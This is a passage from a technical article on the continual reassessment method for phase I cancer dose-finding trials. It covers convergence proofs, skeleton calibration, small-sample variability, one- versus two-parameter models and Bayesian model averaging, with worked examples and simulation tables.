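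If several doses have true toxicity rates within the interval, the trial settles on one of them, which may not be the MTD. If none does and the target lies between the lowest and highest true rates, the trial alternates forever between the two doses whose rates are on either side of the interval. Curves A and B produce the same two failures in the CRM.

The best width depends on how far apart the doses are. An interval of ± 0.10 contained two or more doses for 56 percent of the five-dose curves and 92 percent of the ten-dose ones. Narrowing it to ± 0.05 reduced these shares to 13 and 54 percent, but left no dose in the interval for 33 percent of the five-dose curves. Oron and colleagues advise trial designers to aim for exactly one dose in the interval and, if in doubt, to prefer too many to none. If nothing else is known, they suggest a total width of 1 divided by the number of doses, which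 is ± 0.10 for five doses.

All these figures come from the preprint, revised in 2010. The abstract of the published version, *Dose-finding designs* (Oron, Azriel and Hoff, 2011), again reports that only a small fraction of curves met the 1996 conditions. It adds that the interval design's conditions held more often but "still less than half the time", which does not fit the 53.9 percent in the preprint's most favourable setting. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general pattern. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) also summarizes the study as finding that, for both designs, most of the curves did not meet the conditions for convergence to the MTD.

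### The proof of the conjecture

Oron and colleagues wrote their preprint before anyone had proved Cheung and Chappell's conjecture that funnelling is enough, and they were unsure whether a proof was feasible. Azriel, one of those colleagues, soon formally proved the conjecture in *A note on the robustness of the continual reassessment method* (2012), and described the proof as a solid justification for the method's robustness to a misspecified model.

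With the proof, the curves in the random-curve study that met only the funnelling condition, previously counted as unproven, now count as cases in which the CRM converges. This raises the share of curves on which the CRM is proven to converge from 1.7 to 26.7 percent with five doses and from 0.8 to 45.2 percent with ten. The ten-dose figure is slightly higher than the interval design's best result, so the preprint's finding that the interval design is guaranteed to converge far more often no longer holds for ten doses. The interval design is still ahead with five doses.

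Chen and Mozgunov state the condition formally for the power model, but they keep their assumption that the MTD has exactly the target toxicity, which limits what their result covers. Under that assumption the MTD always nominates itself, because no dose can be closer to the target, so a curve like B can't arise. The earlier sketch doesn't need this assumption.

Funnelling still leaves out many dose-toxicity curves, and no better design could cover them all. In *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-Finding Studies*, Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) proved that a design that eventually settles on one dose can't find the MTD consistently without very strong assumptions about the curve. The practical response was to accept a dose close enough to the target, even if another is slightly closer.

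### Settling for a dose near the target

Cheung and Chappell had already proposed the indifference interval as a measure of how close to the target a design can be expected to settle. A design has an indifference interval of the target plus or minus δ if, after some point, every patient receives a dose whose true DLT rate lies in that interval. The smaller δ is, the less the design's long-run result depends on the shape of the true curve. Cheung illustrates this with two curves, one shallow and one steep, on which dose 3 is the MTD and the target is 0.20. On the shallow curve, a design with a δ of 0.06 will settle at dose 2 or dose 3, because both are within 0.06 of the target. On the steep curve only dose 3 is that close, so the design converges to the MTD.

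For the CRM, we can compute δ from the skeleton alone. The half-width for two neighbouring doses is their estimated distance from the target at the boundary between them. In the six-dose example, where the target is 0.20, the skeleton has half-widths between 0.031 and 0.088, so a trial that settles should settle within about 9 percentage points of the target, provided some dose is that close. The skeleton used for curves A and B, where the target is 0.30, has half-widths of 0.047, 0.064, 0.10 and 0.228, which allow an error of almost 23 points at the top dose. A trial team can therefore compare skeletons before treating anyone, without simulations or knowledge of the true curve.

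O'Quigley and Conaway discuss a related approach that Cheung published in 2005, which accepts any dose whose toxicity lies within a given range. They consider this more realistic in many ways, and report that convergence then requires less restrictive conditions than those of 1996.

In 2009, Lee and Cheung reversed the calculation. A trial team chooses δ first, and their algorithm finds the skeleton with this half-width at every boundary. The algorithm also needs the target θ, the number of doses, and a prior guess ν of which dose is the MTD. *Dose-Finding by the Continual Reassessment Method* (Cheung, 2019), the manual for a widely used software package, documents a ready-made function for it.

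With the power model, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. One example has five doses, a target of 0.30, a prior guess of level 3 and a half-width of 0.05.

1. Set p_3 to the target, 0.30.
2. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, level 3 must have an estimated rate of 0.25. The exponent there is log 0.25 / log 0.30 = 1.151.
3. At the same exponent, level 4 must have an estimated rate of 0.35, so p_4 = 0.35^(1/1.151) = 0.40.
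4. Repeating the step from level 4 gives p_5 = 0.50. Working downwards in the same way gives p_2 = 0.20 and p_1 = 0.12.

The skeleton is therefore 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50. In general, the logarithm of each guess is r times the logarithm of the guess below it, where r = log(θ + δ) / log(θ − δ), and so p_i = θ^(r^(i − ν)). A half-width of 0.10 would spread the guesses to 0.02, 0.12, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.68. Changing ν multiplies all the logarithms by the same factor, which the exponent can undo, so it leaves the family of curves unchanged and affects only the prior and the starting dose.

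With equal half-widths, funnelling follows a simple rule. The CRM nominates a higher dose from any dose whose true rate is below the interval, a lower dose from any dose whose rate is above it, and the same dose from any dose whose rate is inside it. It also stays at the top dose when the whole list is too safe, and at the bottom dose when the whole list is too toxic. The CRM therefore converges to the MTD under the same condition as an interval design with the same interval, even though only the CRM uses a curve. On the five-dose random curves, a skeleton calibrated to ± 0.05 would therefore have met the funnelling condition 53.9 percent of the time, twice as often as the common skeleton. On the ten-dose curves, it would have met the condition 41.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the common skeleton's 45.2 percent.

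Azriel's abstract describes the proof as showing convergence to the MTD, while Oron and Hoff describe it as showing convergence to the specified interval, a result they call weaker but "practically encouraging". The two results are the same if only one dose lies within the interval, but if several do, the proof guarantees only convergence to the interval.

Calibration would work for curve A. Only level 3, at 0.28, lies between 0.25 and 0.35, so a trial with the new skeleton converges to that level and can no longer settle at the dose with 39 percent toxicity. Calibration doesn't help with curve B, where no dose lies in that range and the trial still alternates between the doses with 19 and 42 percent toxicity. Widening the half-width to 0.15 would let the trial settle, but it could settle at either dose. The dose spacing limits what any skeleton can achieve here, and only adding a dose between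 levels 3 and 4 would solve the problem.

### Calibration in practice

Trial statisticians still use Lee and Cheung's method. Wheeler and colleagues recommend it when investigators find it hard to guess the toxicity of each dose. *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* extends this advice to trials that measure a second outcome besides toxicity, and recommends comparing the resulting skeletons by simulation. Cheung's software sets δ to a quarter of the target as a starting point for calculating the sample size, which gives 0.05 for a target of 0.20 and 0.075 for 0.30.

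With this method, the skeleton no longer has to reflect what clinicians believe about each dose, and its values are chosen to make the design behave well. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives two examples of skeletons that would behave badly. The first, 0.12, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.36, would make it hard to tell the middle three doses apart. With a target of 0.20, its half-width between levels 2 and 3 is only about 0.005, so a tiny change in the estimated exponent switches the recommendation between them. The second, 0.01, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, would keep patients at level 2. With the same target, the model fitted at level 2 recommends level 2 again for any true toxicity rate there from about 0.0001 to 0.35, so a trial could stay at that level even if the dose were almost harmless and a higher one were better.

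A calibrated skeleton still needs a suitable prior. *TRAFIC*, the statistical plan for a dose-escalation trial in rheumatoid arthritis, shows the calculation for five doses and a half-width of 0.06. For each half-width they considered, the trial's statisticians chose the prior spread that made all five doses about equally likely to be the MTD before the trial. They point out that a very wide prior may not do this, because it can put most of its weight on extreme exponents, which select the lowest or highest dose.

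Cheung warns that a small half-width δ does not ensure good results in small samples. A small δ requires closely spaced guesses, which make the curve shallow. Oron and Hoff note that shallow curves make the assigned dose more volatile, because a small change in the fitted curve greatly shifts the point where it crosses the target. With a half-width of 0.05 and a target of 0.30, a trial that has treated all its patients at a dose with a true toxicity rate of 0.30 will leave that dose if the observed rate falls below 0.25 or rises above 0.35. With 30 patients, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.084, so chance alone puts it outside those limits more than half the time.

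## Small trials and the dispute over one or two parameters, 2008 to 2013

The convergence proofs need the observed DLT rates to get close to the true ones, and a phase I trial has too few patients for that. If the true rate at a dose is 0.30 and six patients receive it, there is a 42 percent chance of at most one DLT, which would make the dose look safe, and a 26 percent chance of three or more, which would make it look far too toxic. Using data from other doses would help if the curve had the right shape. Oron and Hoff point out that it helps little when the curve is wrong, so the trial needs enough patients for the observed rates at individual doses near the target to become accurate. The errors in those rates shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the errors takes four times as many patients.

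Chance errors also affect which doses the next patients receive. An unlucky start to a dose-finding trial can send them to the wrong dose, where their results provide little information about the right one, so the early error may not average out as it would in an ordinary sample. The CRM weights all patients equally in each fit, but Oron and Hoff note that the first patients' results enter every decision, while the last patients' results enter only the final estimate.

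### Trials with a misleading start

In 2008, Resche-Rigon, Zohar and Chevret described an extreme case, which Oron and Hoff retell. A trial in children looked for a dose with a 10 percent rate of treatment failure, so failures took the place of DLTs. With the six levels numbered from lowest to highest risk of failure, the skeleton was 0.001, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, and the trial started at level 3. The first patient's treatment failed. The design moved to level 1 and stayed there to the end, although none of the ten patients treated there had a failure. It would have taken 14 successes in a row to reach level 2. The investigators called the first observation "inordinately influential".

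Oron and Hoff add that the skeleton made this worse. The model already put the risk at level 1 close to zero, so successes there hardly changed the fitted curve. If the skeleton had put that risk at 0.01 instead of 0.001, eight successes would have been enough. Resche-Rigon and colleagues suggested giving older observations less weight in future trials, but they did not do so in their next one, which had 25 patients and five doses. After failures in the sixth and tenth patients, the next ten patients received one of the two highest doses. The final estimate was either the third dose, which six patients had received, or the second, which only one had, depending on the estimation method.

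Early patients without toxicity can also mislead a trial. In 2004, Mathew and colleagues published a prostate cancer trial with six doses, a target of 0.30 and the skeleton 0.07, 0.16, 0.30, 0.40, 0.46, 0.53. None of the first six patients, all treated at level 3, had a DLT. The trial had no rule against skipping doses and went straight to level 6, where three of four patients had a DLT. It then went down to level 4, where five of six had one, and back to level 3, where three of six did. The investigators recommended level 3, after 11 of the 22 patients had experienced a DLT. When Oron and Hoff refitted the model, it gave a risk of 0.43 at level 3 and 0.28 at level 2, which no patient had received. Without the first six patients, the data pointed to level 1.

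Two other trials in Oron and Hoff's review look like successes, but nobody knows the true DLT rates in a real trial, so we can't tell whether they found the MTD or only settled early on a dose that was close enough. One gave 18 of its 25 patients the dose it finally recommended. The other gave its last 23 patients all the same dose, and seven of them had a DLT, which is as close to the 30 percent target as is possible with 23 patients.

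### How much identical trials differ

In a simulation, the true rates are known. Oron and Hoff simulated trials with six doses, a target of 0.30 and 32 patients treated in pairs. They used six true curves, each with its MTD at a different dose and no close competitor, and ran 1,000 trials on each. They compared three designs:

- The CRM with the power model, the skeleton 0.05, 0.11, 0.22, 0.40, 0.60, 0.78 and a ban on moving more than one level at a time.
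- The interval design described earlier, with limits of 0.20 and 0.40.
- An up-and-down design, which goes up one level if neither patient in the last pair had a DLT and otherwise goes down one. It ignores earlier results when choosing doses, but the final estimate of the MTD uses all of them.

They also ran the CRM with three priors. Prior A slightly favours the lower and middle doses, prior B spreads its weight more evenly and is the default in Cheung's software, and prior C strongly favours the lower half of the range. The table shows how often each version picked the MTD after all 32 patients.

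| True curve | MTD | Convergence conditions the CRM meets | CRM, prior A (%) | CRM, prior B (%) | CRM, prior C (%) | Interval (%) | Up-and-down (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Level 1 | 1996 conditions | 62.1 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| Gamma | Level 2 | Funnelling only | 47.4 | 45.9 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 51.2 |
| Normal | Level 3 | 1996 conditions | 67.5 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
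| Lognormal | Level 4 | Funnelling only | 59.3 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Weibull | Level 5 | Neither | 47.2 | 50.6 | 29.7 | 42.6 | 45.0 |
| Logistic | Level 6 | Neither | 29.3 | 41.0 | 7.2 | 48.5 | 54.6 |

The CRM with prior A was right in an average of 52 percent of trials across the six curves, and the other two designs were right in 54 percent. The choice of prior often mattered more than the choice of design. When the MTD was level 6, the CRM found it in 41 percent of trials with prior B but in 7 percent with prior C, under which that level had a probability of only 0.002.

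The convergence conditions matter somewhat even in these short trials. The CRM did best on the two curves that meet the 1996 conditions. With prior A, doubling the number of patients from 16 to 32 raised the success rate only from 26 to 29 percent on the logistic curve, which does not meet even the funnelling condition, but by 10 to 15 percentage points on most of the other curves. This supports Chen and Mozgunov's view that a defect in limiting behaviour can show up at ordinary sample sizes. The support is weak, though, because prior A also gave level 6 little weight, and the success rate on the logistic curve was much better with prior B.

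The averages were similar, but individual trials differed widely. On the normal curve, the CRM typically treated 11 of the 15 pairs after the first at the MTD, and the average was about 8.5. But in 14 percent of trials it treated two pairs or fewer at the MTD, fewer than an equal split over the six doses would give. On the gamma curve the MTD was the starting dose, but a fifth of the trials left it after the first pair and never returned. Up-and-down was much steadier. It typically treated five or six pairs at the MTD, and most trials were within two pairs of that.

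These differences could have arisen because some trials happened to enrol more sensitive patients. To check this, Oron and Hoff gave every trial on a given curve the same 32 simulated patients and changed only the order in which they arrived. The number of pairs treated at the MTD varied almost as much as before, so most of the variation came from the order. Order affected the interval design just as much, although that design has no curve and no prior. Like the CRM, it assigns the next patients to the dose with the best current estimate, even if that dose is only slightly ahead and the estimates are poor. After a few pairs, one more result rarely changes which dose is ahead.

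A run of patients at one dose is poor evidence that the dose is right, though many investigators find it reassuring and some designs stop the trial at that point. In the simulations, about half of the CRM trials had given five pairs in a row the same dose by the eighth pair, and 80 to 90 percent had by the twelfth. This happened at about the same pace on all six curves, including those on which the design often chose badly. Trials that settled early were no more likely to have settled on the MTD.

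Oron and Hoff then repeated the comparison with 25 patients, treated one at a time, on 2,000 random curves with seven doses. The CRM picked the MTD in 53 percent of these trials and the other two designs in 51 percent. The CRM gave at least half of the patients the MTD in 43 percent of trials, against 12 percent for up-and-down. But in 29 percent of trials it gave the MTD to fewer patients than an equal split across doses would have, against 14 percent for up-and-down. With four doses instead of seven, all three designs picked the MTD at least 75 percent of the time. Oron and Hoff advise planning for at least five or six patients per dose level, and warn that with about 20 patients and six or more levels, no design is likely to pick the MTD more than half of the time.

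This is good evidence that averages hide a real risk, but it doesn't show which design is better for patients. Up-and-down is consistent partly because it keeps changing the dose, so even in a trial that goes well, about half the patients receive a dose other than the MTD. Oron and Hoff concede that the CRM treats more patients at the MTD on average. They also cite earlier simulations by O'Quigley and colleagues in which the one-parameter CRM did almost as well as an imaginary trial where the doses each patient could tolerate were known. This suggests that most of the wrong choices come from having so few patients, and that a better curve would not prevent them.

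### A recommendation to escalate after two toxicities

The best-known argument for a more flexible curve comes from a real trial. *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer, 2008) describes a trial with 15 doses and a target of 0.30. The trial began with the one-parameter power model and a skeleton that placed the MTD at dose 10. The investigators at first went up one level at a time from dose 1. By Oron and Hoff's count, none of the 16 patients at the first four doses had a DLT. The model's estimate of the MTD rose to dose 12, and the investigators agreed to skip from dose 4 to dose 7. Both patients at dose 7 had a DLT, but the model then recommended dose 9.

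The table shows a later reconstruction from Brock (2023), *Two-parameter logistic model for dose-finding by Neuenschwander, Branson & Gsponer*. It covers the lowest ten doses and lists four patients at dose 3, whereas Oron and Hoff list five. The last three columns give the estimated risk after the two DLTs under three models.

| Dose level | Amount | DLTs / patients | Original skeleton | One parameter, original skeleton | One parameter, wider skeleton | Two parameters |
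|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0/3 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0/4 | 0.015 | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 5 | 0/4 | 0.02 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 10 | 0/4 | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 15 | none treated | 0.03 | 0.132 | 0.198 | 0.206 |
| 6 | 20 | none treated | 0.04 | 0.154 | 0.282 | 0.269 |
| 7 | 25 | 2/2 | 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.376 | 0.326 |
| 8 | 30 | none treated | 0.10 | 0.253 | 0.469 | 0.378 |
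| 9 | 40 | none treated | 0.17 | 0.342 | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 50 | none treated | 0.30 | 0.476 | 0.642 | 0.537 |

The original model was not flexible enough for these data. Its initial risk estimates rise only from 0.01 to 0.05 over the first seven doses, so it can't assign a high risk to dose 7 without also assigning high risks to lower doses. To put dose 7 at the target of 0.30, the exponent would have to fall to 0.40, which would put the risk at dose 4 at 0.23. If those risks were correct, the chance of seeing no DLT in the first 16 patients would be only about 3 percent. The fitted risk at dose 7 was therefore only 0.17, even though both patients at that dose had had a DLT. Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, gives an exponent of about 0.6 for the same data and would also have sent the next patient above dose 7, so the prior was not the main cause of the low estimate.

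Cheung's result that the Bayesian CRM never escalates right after a DLT does not apply here, because his proof assumes that the patient with the DLT received the dose the model recommended. The model had recommended dose 12 while the patients were at dose 7, so even after the two DLTs lowered the recommendation by three levels, it was still above the current dose. The same can happen in any trial that starts far below its prior guess and escalates one level at a time.

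The investigators paused the trial, and Neuenschwander and colleagues replaced the model with a logistic curve that has two parameters. If d is the dose, d* a fixed reference dose and π the probability of DLT, the curve is

log(π / (1 − π)) = b + c × log(d / d*), with c above 0.

The parameter b sets the risk at the reference dose and c sets how steeply risk rises with dose. The curve uses the actual doses, so it needs no skeleton, but it needs a joint prior for b and c. With the highest dose as the reference and the prior settings that Brock gives, the typical prior curve has a risk of 0.28 at dose 9 and 0.36 at dose 10. The new model's initial guess of the MTD was therefore almost the same as the old one's. The new model reacted differently because its curve could become steeper between dose 4 and dose 7.

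They also changed how the design chooses a dose. Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013) explain the method in *bcrm*. It divides the possible DLT rates into ranges, such as underdosing, target dosing, overdosing and severe overdosing, and assigns a loss to each. For every dose, the posterior distribution gives the probability that its true rate lies in each range. The design multiplies each probability by the loss for that range, adds the results and picks the dose with the smallest total. Two doses with the same average estimate can have different totals, because one may be much more likely to be severely toxic.

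With the new model and the new rule, the recommendation was dose 6. The remaining nine patients received that dose, two had a DLT, and dose 6 became the recommended MTD. With the original model, the recommendation would still have been dose 8 at that point.

Brock's reconstruction helps to separate the effect of the second parameter from that of the decision rule. If the two-parameter model picks the dose whose estimated DLT risk is closest to 0.30, it stays at dose 7, where both patients had a DLT. In *A207 NBG*, a manual page for the dose-finding software `escalation`, the same model moves down to dose 6 only when a rule that penalizes overdosing is added. This rule is later than the original one but has the same purpose. The second parameter was enough to prevent the dose from rising, but the step down depended on the decision rule.

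A better skeleton would also have worked. Brock calculated the wider one in the table with a half-width of 0.05, whereas the original has a half-width of only about 0.013 between doses 6 and 7. The wider skeleton's guessed DLT probabilities rise from 0.03 at dose 1 to 0.20 at dose 4, 0.50 at dose 7 and 0.74 at dose 10. With it, the one-parameter model de-escalates to dose 6 without any special rule. The model can then fit a DLT probability at the target for dose 7 while keeping dose 4 at about 0.06, which makes the chance of no DLT in the first 16 patients 66 percent instead of 3 percent. Brock says the case has become a teaching example of how not to choose a skeleton. The investigators did not have Lee and Cheung's calibration method, which appeared a year after Neuenschwander and colleagues' paper.

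The trial therefore shows that a one-parameter model with a poor skeleton can lead to dangerous dose recommendations, but it does not show that one parameter is too few. Neuenschwander and colleagues also compared their approach with the CRM in simulations and reported similar operating characteristics.

### The case against a second parameter

O'Quigley and others object that a design can't estimate two parameters if it settles on one dose. In the long run, its data give only the DLT rate at that dose, and many combinations of b and c reproduce that rate exactly.

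Suppose that nearly all the patients in a trial with the doses above received dose 7, and 22 percent of them had a DLT. A shallow curve with c = 0.5 and a steep one with c = 3 can both fit this rate. On the shallow curve the risk is only 0.285 at dose 10, so dose 10 is closest to the target of 0.30. On the steep curve the risk is 0.33 at dose 8, so dose 8 is closest. Treating more patients at dose 7 would not help to choose between the curves. A one-parameter model gives a single answer, dose 8 with either of the two skeletons, but only because the skeleton fixes the slope in advance.

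In 2008 this became an open dispute. Gerke and Siedentop argued that the two-parameter CRM, as the ADEPT software implements it, works at least as well as the one-parameter version. Shu and O'Quigley (2008), in *Dose-escalation designs in oncology*, replied that ADEPT contained nothing essentially new, since the 1990 paper had already described two-parameter models. They also said that the favourable results came from three "highly particular, and somewhat contrived, situations". Their main objection was that the parameter estimates are inconsistent, meaning they need not converge to the true values however many patients the trial treats. They also gave an example of erratic behaviour in a small sample, in which a single patient receives level 1 of six and has a DLT, and the model recommends level 6 for the next patient.

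A one-parameter power model can't do this, because any DLT raises its estimated risk at every dose. A two-parameter model can also account for a DLT at the lowest dose with a flatter curve. If the fitted risk rose only from 0.22 at level 1 to 0.28 at level 6, for instance, level 6 would be closest to a target of 0.30. Shu and O'Quigley say that such behaviour is not common, but that doses are generally much less stable with two parameters. A ban on skipping doses would prevent this jump but wouldn't improve the estimates.

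The inconsistency argument is correct, but it doesn't show that a trial will choose the wrong dose. A trial can find the right dose without the right parameters, as the one-parameter CRM often does when its curve is wrong. Both models can match the observed rate at the dose where the patients are. Neither has much data at the neighbouring doses, so the one-parameter model's estimates there depend on the skeleton, and the two-parameter model's depend on the prior for the slope. The advantage of one parameter is that statisticians have proved conditions under which the model converges to the right dose despite a wrong curve. Oron and Hoff knew of no such proof for models with several parameters.

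A second parameter is most useful early on, when a trial has recent results from several doses. In the Neuenschwander trial, patients had received five different doses, and the contrast between the first four and dose 7 provided a good deal of information about the slope. Once patients concentrate on one dose, that information stops growing, and the slope estimate depends on the prior for the rest. Sweeting and colleagues argue that the two-parameter model allows proper statements about the risk at each dose if the model is right, but that the prior will dominate its estimates for untested doses. They also cite 2009 work by Paoletti and Kramar, who found the model unstable when patients are concentrated at one dose.

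A second parameter doesn't protect a trial from an unlucky start either. Oron and Hoff simulated a two-parameter Bayesian design with eight doses and one patient at a time, and found that the number of patients treated at the MTD varied as much as with one parameter. The design also settled sooner, with 45 percent of trials on one curve and 42 percent on another having given the same dose five times in a row by the tenth patient, against 33 and 32 percent for the one-parameter CRM. They suggest that a prior may become more influential as a model gains parameters. Variation fell more with a hybrid design that follows the up-and-down rule unless the CRM gives strong enough grounds to override it. On the six curves in the first simulation, the hybrid was right about as often as the other designs, and it treated one or two more pairs of patients at the MTD than up-and-down alone.

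The two-parameter model has become more common in practice, and *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* (2025) calls it the predominant method in the recent literature. The theorems of 1996 and 2012 don't cover it, so a team that chooses it has to use simulations to learn how its prior behaves, including what the design would recommend if the first patients were unusually sensitive or tolerant.

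## Averaging over several dose-toxicity curves, 2009 to 2017

Using several skeletons at once, while keeping the single parameter, also makes the design less dependent on one curve. *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* compared six skeletons by simulation and found that the choice strongly affects how often a trial recommends too high or too low a dose. It also reports that most CRM studies use a skeleton from O'Quigley and colleagues without justifying it.

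Yin and Yuan (2009), in *Bayesian Model Averaging Continual Reassessment Method in Phase I Clinical Trials*, say that having to specify a skeleton was a major obstacle to doctors' acceptance of the CRM. Doctors often had several guesses about a new drug's toxicity and did not want to commit to one. Yin and Yuan proposed fitting a separate CRM to the same data for each guess and combining the results by Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which weights each model's estimates by its posterior probability.

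### How the averaging works

The design, called the BMA-CRM, follows these steps:

1. The investigators write down several skeletons. Skeleton k has the guesses p_k1, p_k2 and so on, and its working model puts the risk at dose i at p_ki^a, with its own exponent a. Yin and Yuan give the logarithm of a a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.
2. Each skeleton gets a prior weight. If the investigators have no preference among K skeletons, each gets 1/K.
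3. After each cohort, the statistician computes every skeleton's marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the observed outcomes under that skeleton, averaged over the prior for a.
4. The posterior weight of a skeleton is its prior weight times its marginal likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all skeletons.
5. Each skeleton gives a posterior mean risk for every dose. The averaged estimate for a dose is the sum of these means, each multiplied by its skeleton's posterior weight.
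6. The design finds the dose whose averaged estimate is closest to the target and moves one level towards it, or stays if the current dose is the closest. After the last cohort, the closest dose becomes the recommended MTD.
7. The trial stops early if the probability that the lowest dose's risk exceeds the target, averaged over the skeletons in the same way, is above 0.90.

### One cohort and two skeletons

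A trial in metastatic prostate cancer, *A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene*, used this design with three doses of lycopene, a target of 0.20 and cohorts of three. Its two skeletons were 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 (A) and 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 (B). Suppose each skeleton has a prior weight of one half and none of the first three patients, treated at level 1, has a DLT. The trial used a normal prior for the logarithm of a, but this example uses the exponential prior with mean 1 from the original CRM so that the calculation can be done by hand.

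The likelihood of three patients without a DLT is (1 − p_1^a)^3. Under the exponential prior, the average of p_1^(ka) is 1 / (1 + kλ), where λ = |log p_1|, so the marginal likelihood is

1 − 3/(1 + λ) + 3/(1 + 2λ) − 1/(1 + 3λ).

For skeleton A, λ is 2.996 and the marginal likelihood is 0.578. For skeleton B, λ is 2.526 and the marginal likelihood is 0.528. Dividing each marginal likelihood by their sum gives the posterior weights, 0.523 and 0.477.

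| | Posterior weight | Risk at level 1 | Risk at level 2 | Risk at level 3 | Closest to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton A | 0.523 | 0.077 | 0.117 | 0.191 | Level 3 |
| Skeleton B | 0.477 | 0.090 | 0.175 | 0.325 | Level 2 |
| Average | | 0.083 | 0.145 | 0.255 | Levels 2 and 3, nearly tied |

The design can go up only one level at a time, so the next cohort gets level 2 regardless of the near tie. The averaged probability that level 1 is too toxic is 0.14, so there is no reason to stop.

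One cohort has hardly changed the weights. Even three DLTs in three patients would raise skeleton B's weight only to 0.54. The marginal likelihood also uses only each skeleton's guess for the first dose, 0.05 or 0.08. The cohort therefore provided a little evidence about how high the guesses should be and none about the shape of the curve. Uncertainty about that shape is the reason for using several skeletons.

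Finding out which skeleton has the better shape requires results from at least two doses, however many patients receive level 1. Each skeleton can match any single DLT rate by adjusting its exponent, so with data from one dose the skeletons differ only in how probable that rate was under their priors. If thousands of patients received level 1 and 20 percent of them had a DLT, the weights would converge to 0.48 and 0.52.

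### The simulations

Yin and Yuan tested the method on trials with eight doses, a target of 0.30 and at most 30 patients in cohorts of three, starting at level 1. They gave equal prior weights to four skeletons:

| Dose level | Skeleton 1 | Skeleton 2 | Skeleton 3 | Skeleton 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
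| 4 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

They ran 10,000 trials in each of nine scenarios, so the percentages below have a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The table shows how often each design chose the MTD in the eight scenarios that have a dose at the target.

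| Scenario | MTD | Skeleton 1 alone (%) | Skeleton 2 alone (%) | Skeleton 3 alone (%) | Skeleton 4 alone (%) | Averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 7 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 59.3 | 44.8 | 51.5 |
| 2 | Level 6 | 43.6 | 28.4 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| 3 | Level 3 | 48.5 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| 4 | Level 2 | 42.6 | 46.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| 5 | Level 3 | 33.2 | 41.9 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
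| 6 | Level 5 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 60.2 |
| 7 | Level 6 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 46.6 |
| 8 | Level 8 | 69.7 | 90.6 | 47.3 | 72.1 | 74.8 |

Averaging beat the worst single skeleton in all eight scenarios, by 4 to 27 percentage points. It matched the best skeleton only in scenario 4, where most of the designs were nearly equal, and fell short of it by 2 to 16 points in the others. Since nobody knows in advance which skeleton is best, it is reasonable to accept a usually small loss against the best one in exchange for protection from the worst.

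Averaging helps more in the worst cases than it does overall. Over the eight scenarios, averaging found the MTD in 53 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for picking one of the four skeletons at random and 51 percent for skeletons 3 and 4, the best single ones. But in scenario 8, skeleton 3 was 43 percentage points behind the best skeleton, while averaging was never more than 16 points behind the best skeleton in any scenario.

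In the ninth scenario every dose was too toxic, with a true DLT risk of 40 percent at level 1 and more at the others. Averaging stopped 59 percent of these trials without recommending a dose, but recommended one of the toxic doses in the other 41 percent. The single skeletons did about as badly, stopping between 54 and 61 percent of trials.

### Why averaging could not fix scenario 1

In scenario 1, the true risks at levels 6, 7 and 8, the top three doses, were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. With skeleton 2 alone, 56.9 percent of trials recommended level 8, where half of patients would have a DLT. To see why, we can fit each skeleton exactly to the true risk at level 7 and look at its estimates for levels 6 and 8.

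| | Estimate at level 6 | Estimate at level 8 | Trials choosing level 7 (%) | Trials choosing level 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.50 | | |
| Skeleton 3 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 59.3 | 13.1 |
| Skeleton 1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 52.6 | 29.9 |
| Skeleton 4 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Skeleton 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 30.8 | 56.9 |
| Averaging | | | 51.5 | 30.6 |

Trials select the MTD more often when the skeleton is steeper around it. Skeleton 2 puts the DLT probability at level 8 only 4 percentage points above the target, so a few patients without a DLT at level 7 are enough to move the next cohort to level 8.

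All four skeletons are too flat here. The bias from a wrong skeleton "can be averaged out", as Yin and Yuan hope, only if some skeletons err upwards and others downwards. An average of 0.34, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.47 can't reach 0.50 with any weights. Averaging recommended level 8 in 30.6 percent of trials. This is much better than skeleton 2 alone, but almost one trial in three would still have sent a drug into further testing at a dose that harms half of patients. Using skeleton 3 alone would have led to this mistake less than half as often.

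In scenario 1, all four skeletons meet the funnelling condition, so by Azriel's 2012 theorem a CRM with any one of them, including skeleton 2, would converge to level 7 if the trial continued without limit. With 30 patients, however, the CRM with skeleton 2 selects level 8 almost twice as often as level 7. This supports Yin and Yuan's view that asymptotic results are "not very relevant" to trials of 20 to 40 patients.

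### How quickly the weights change

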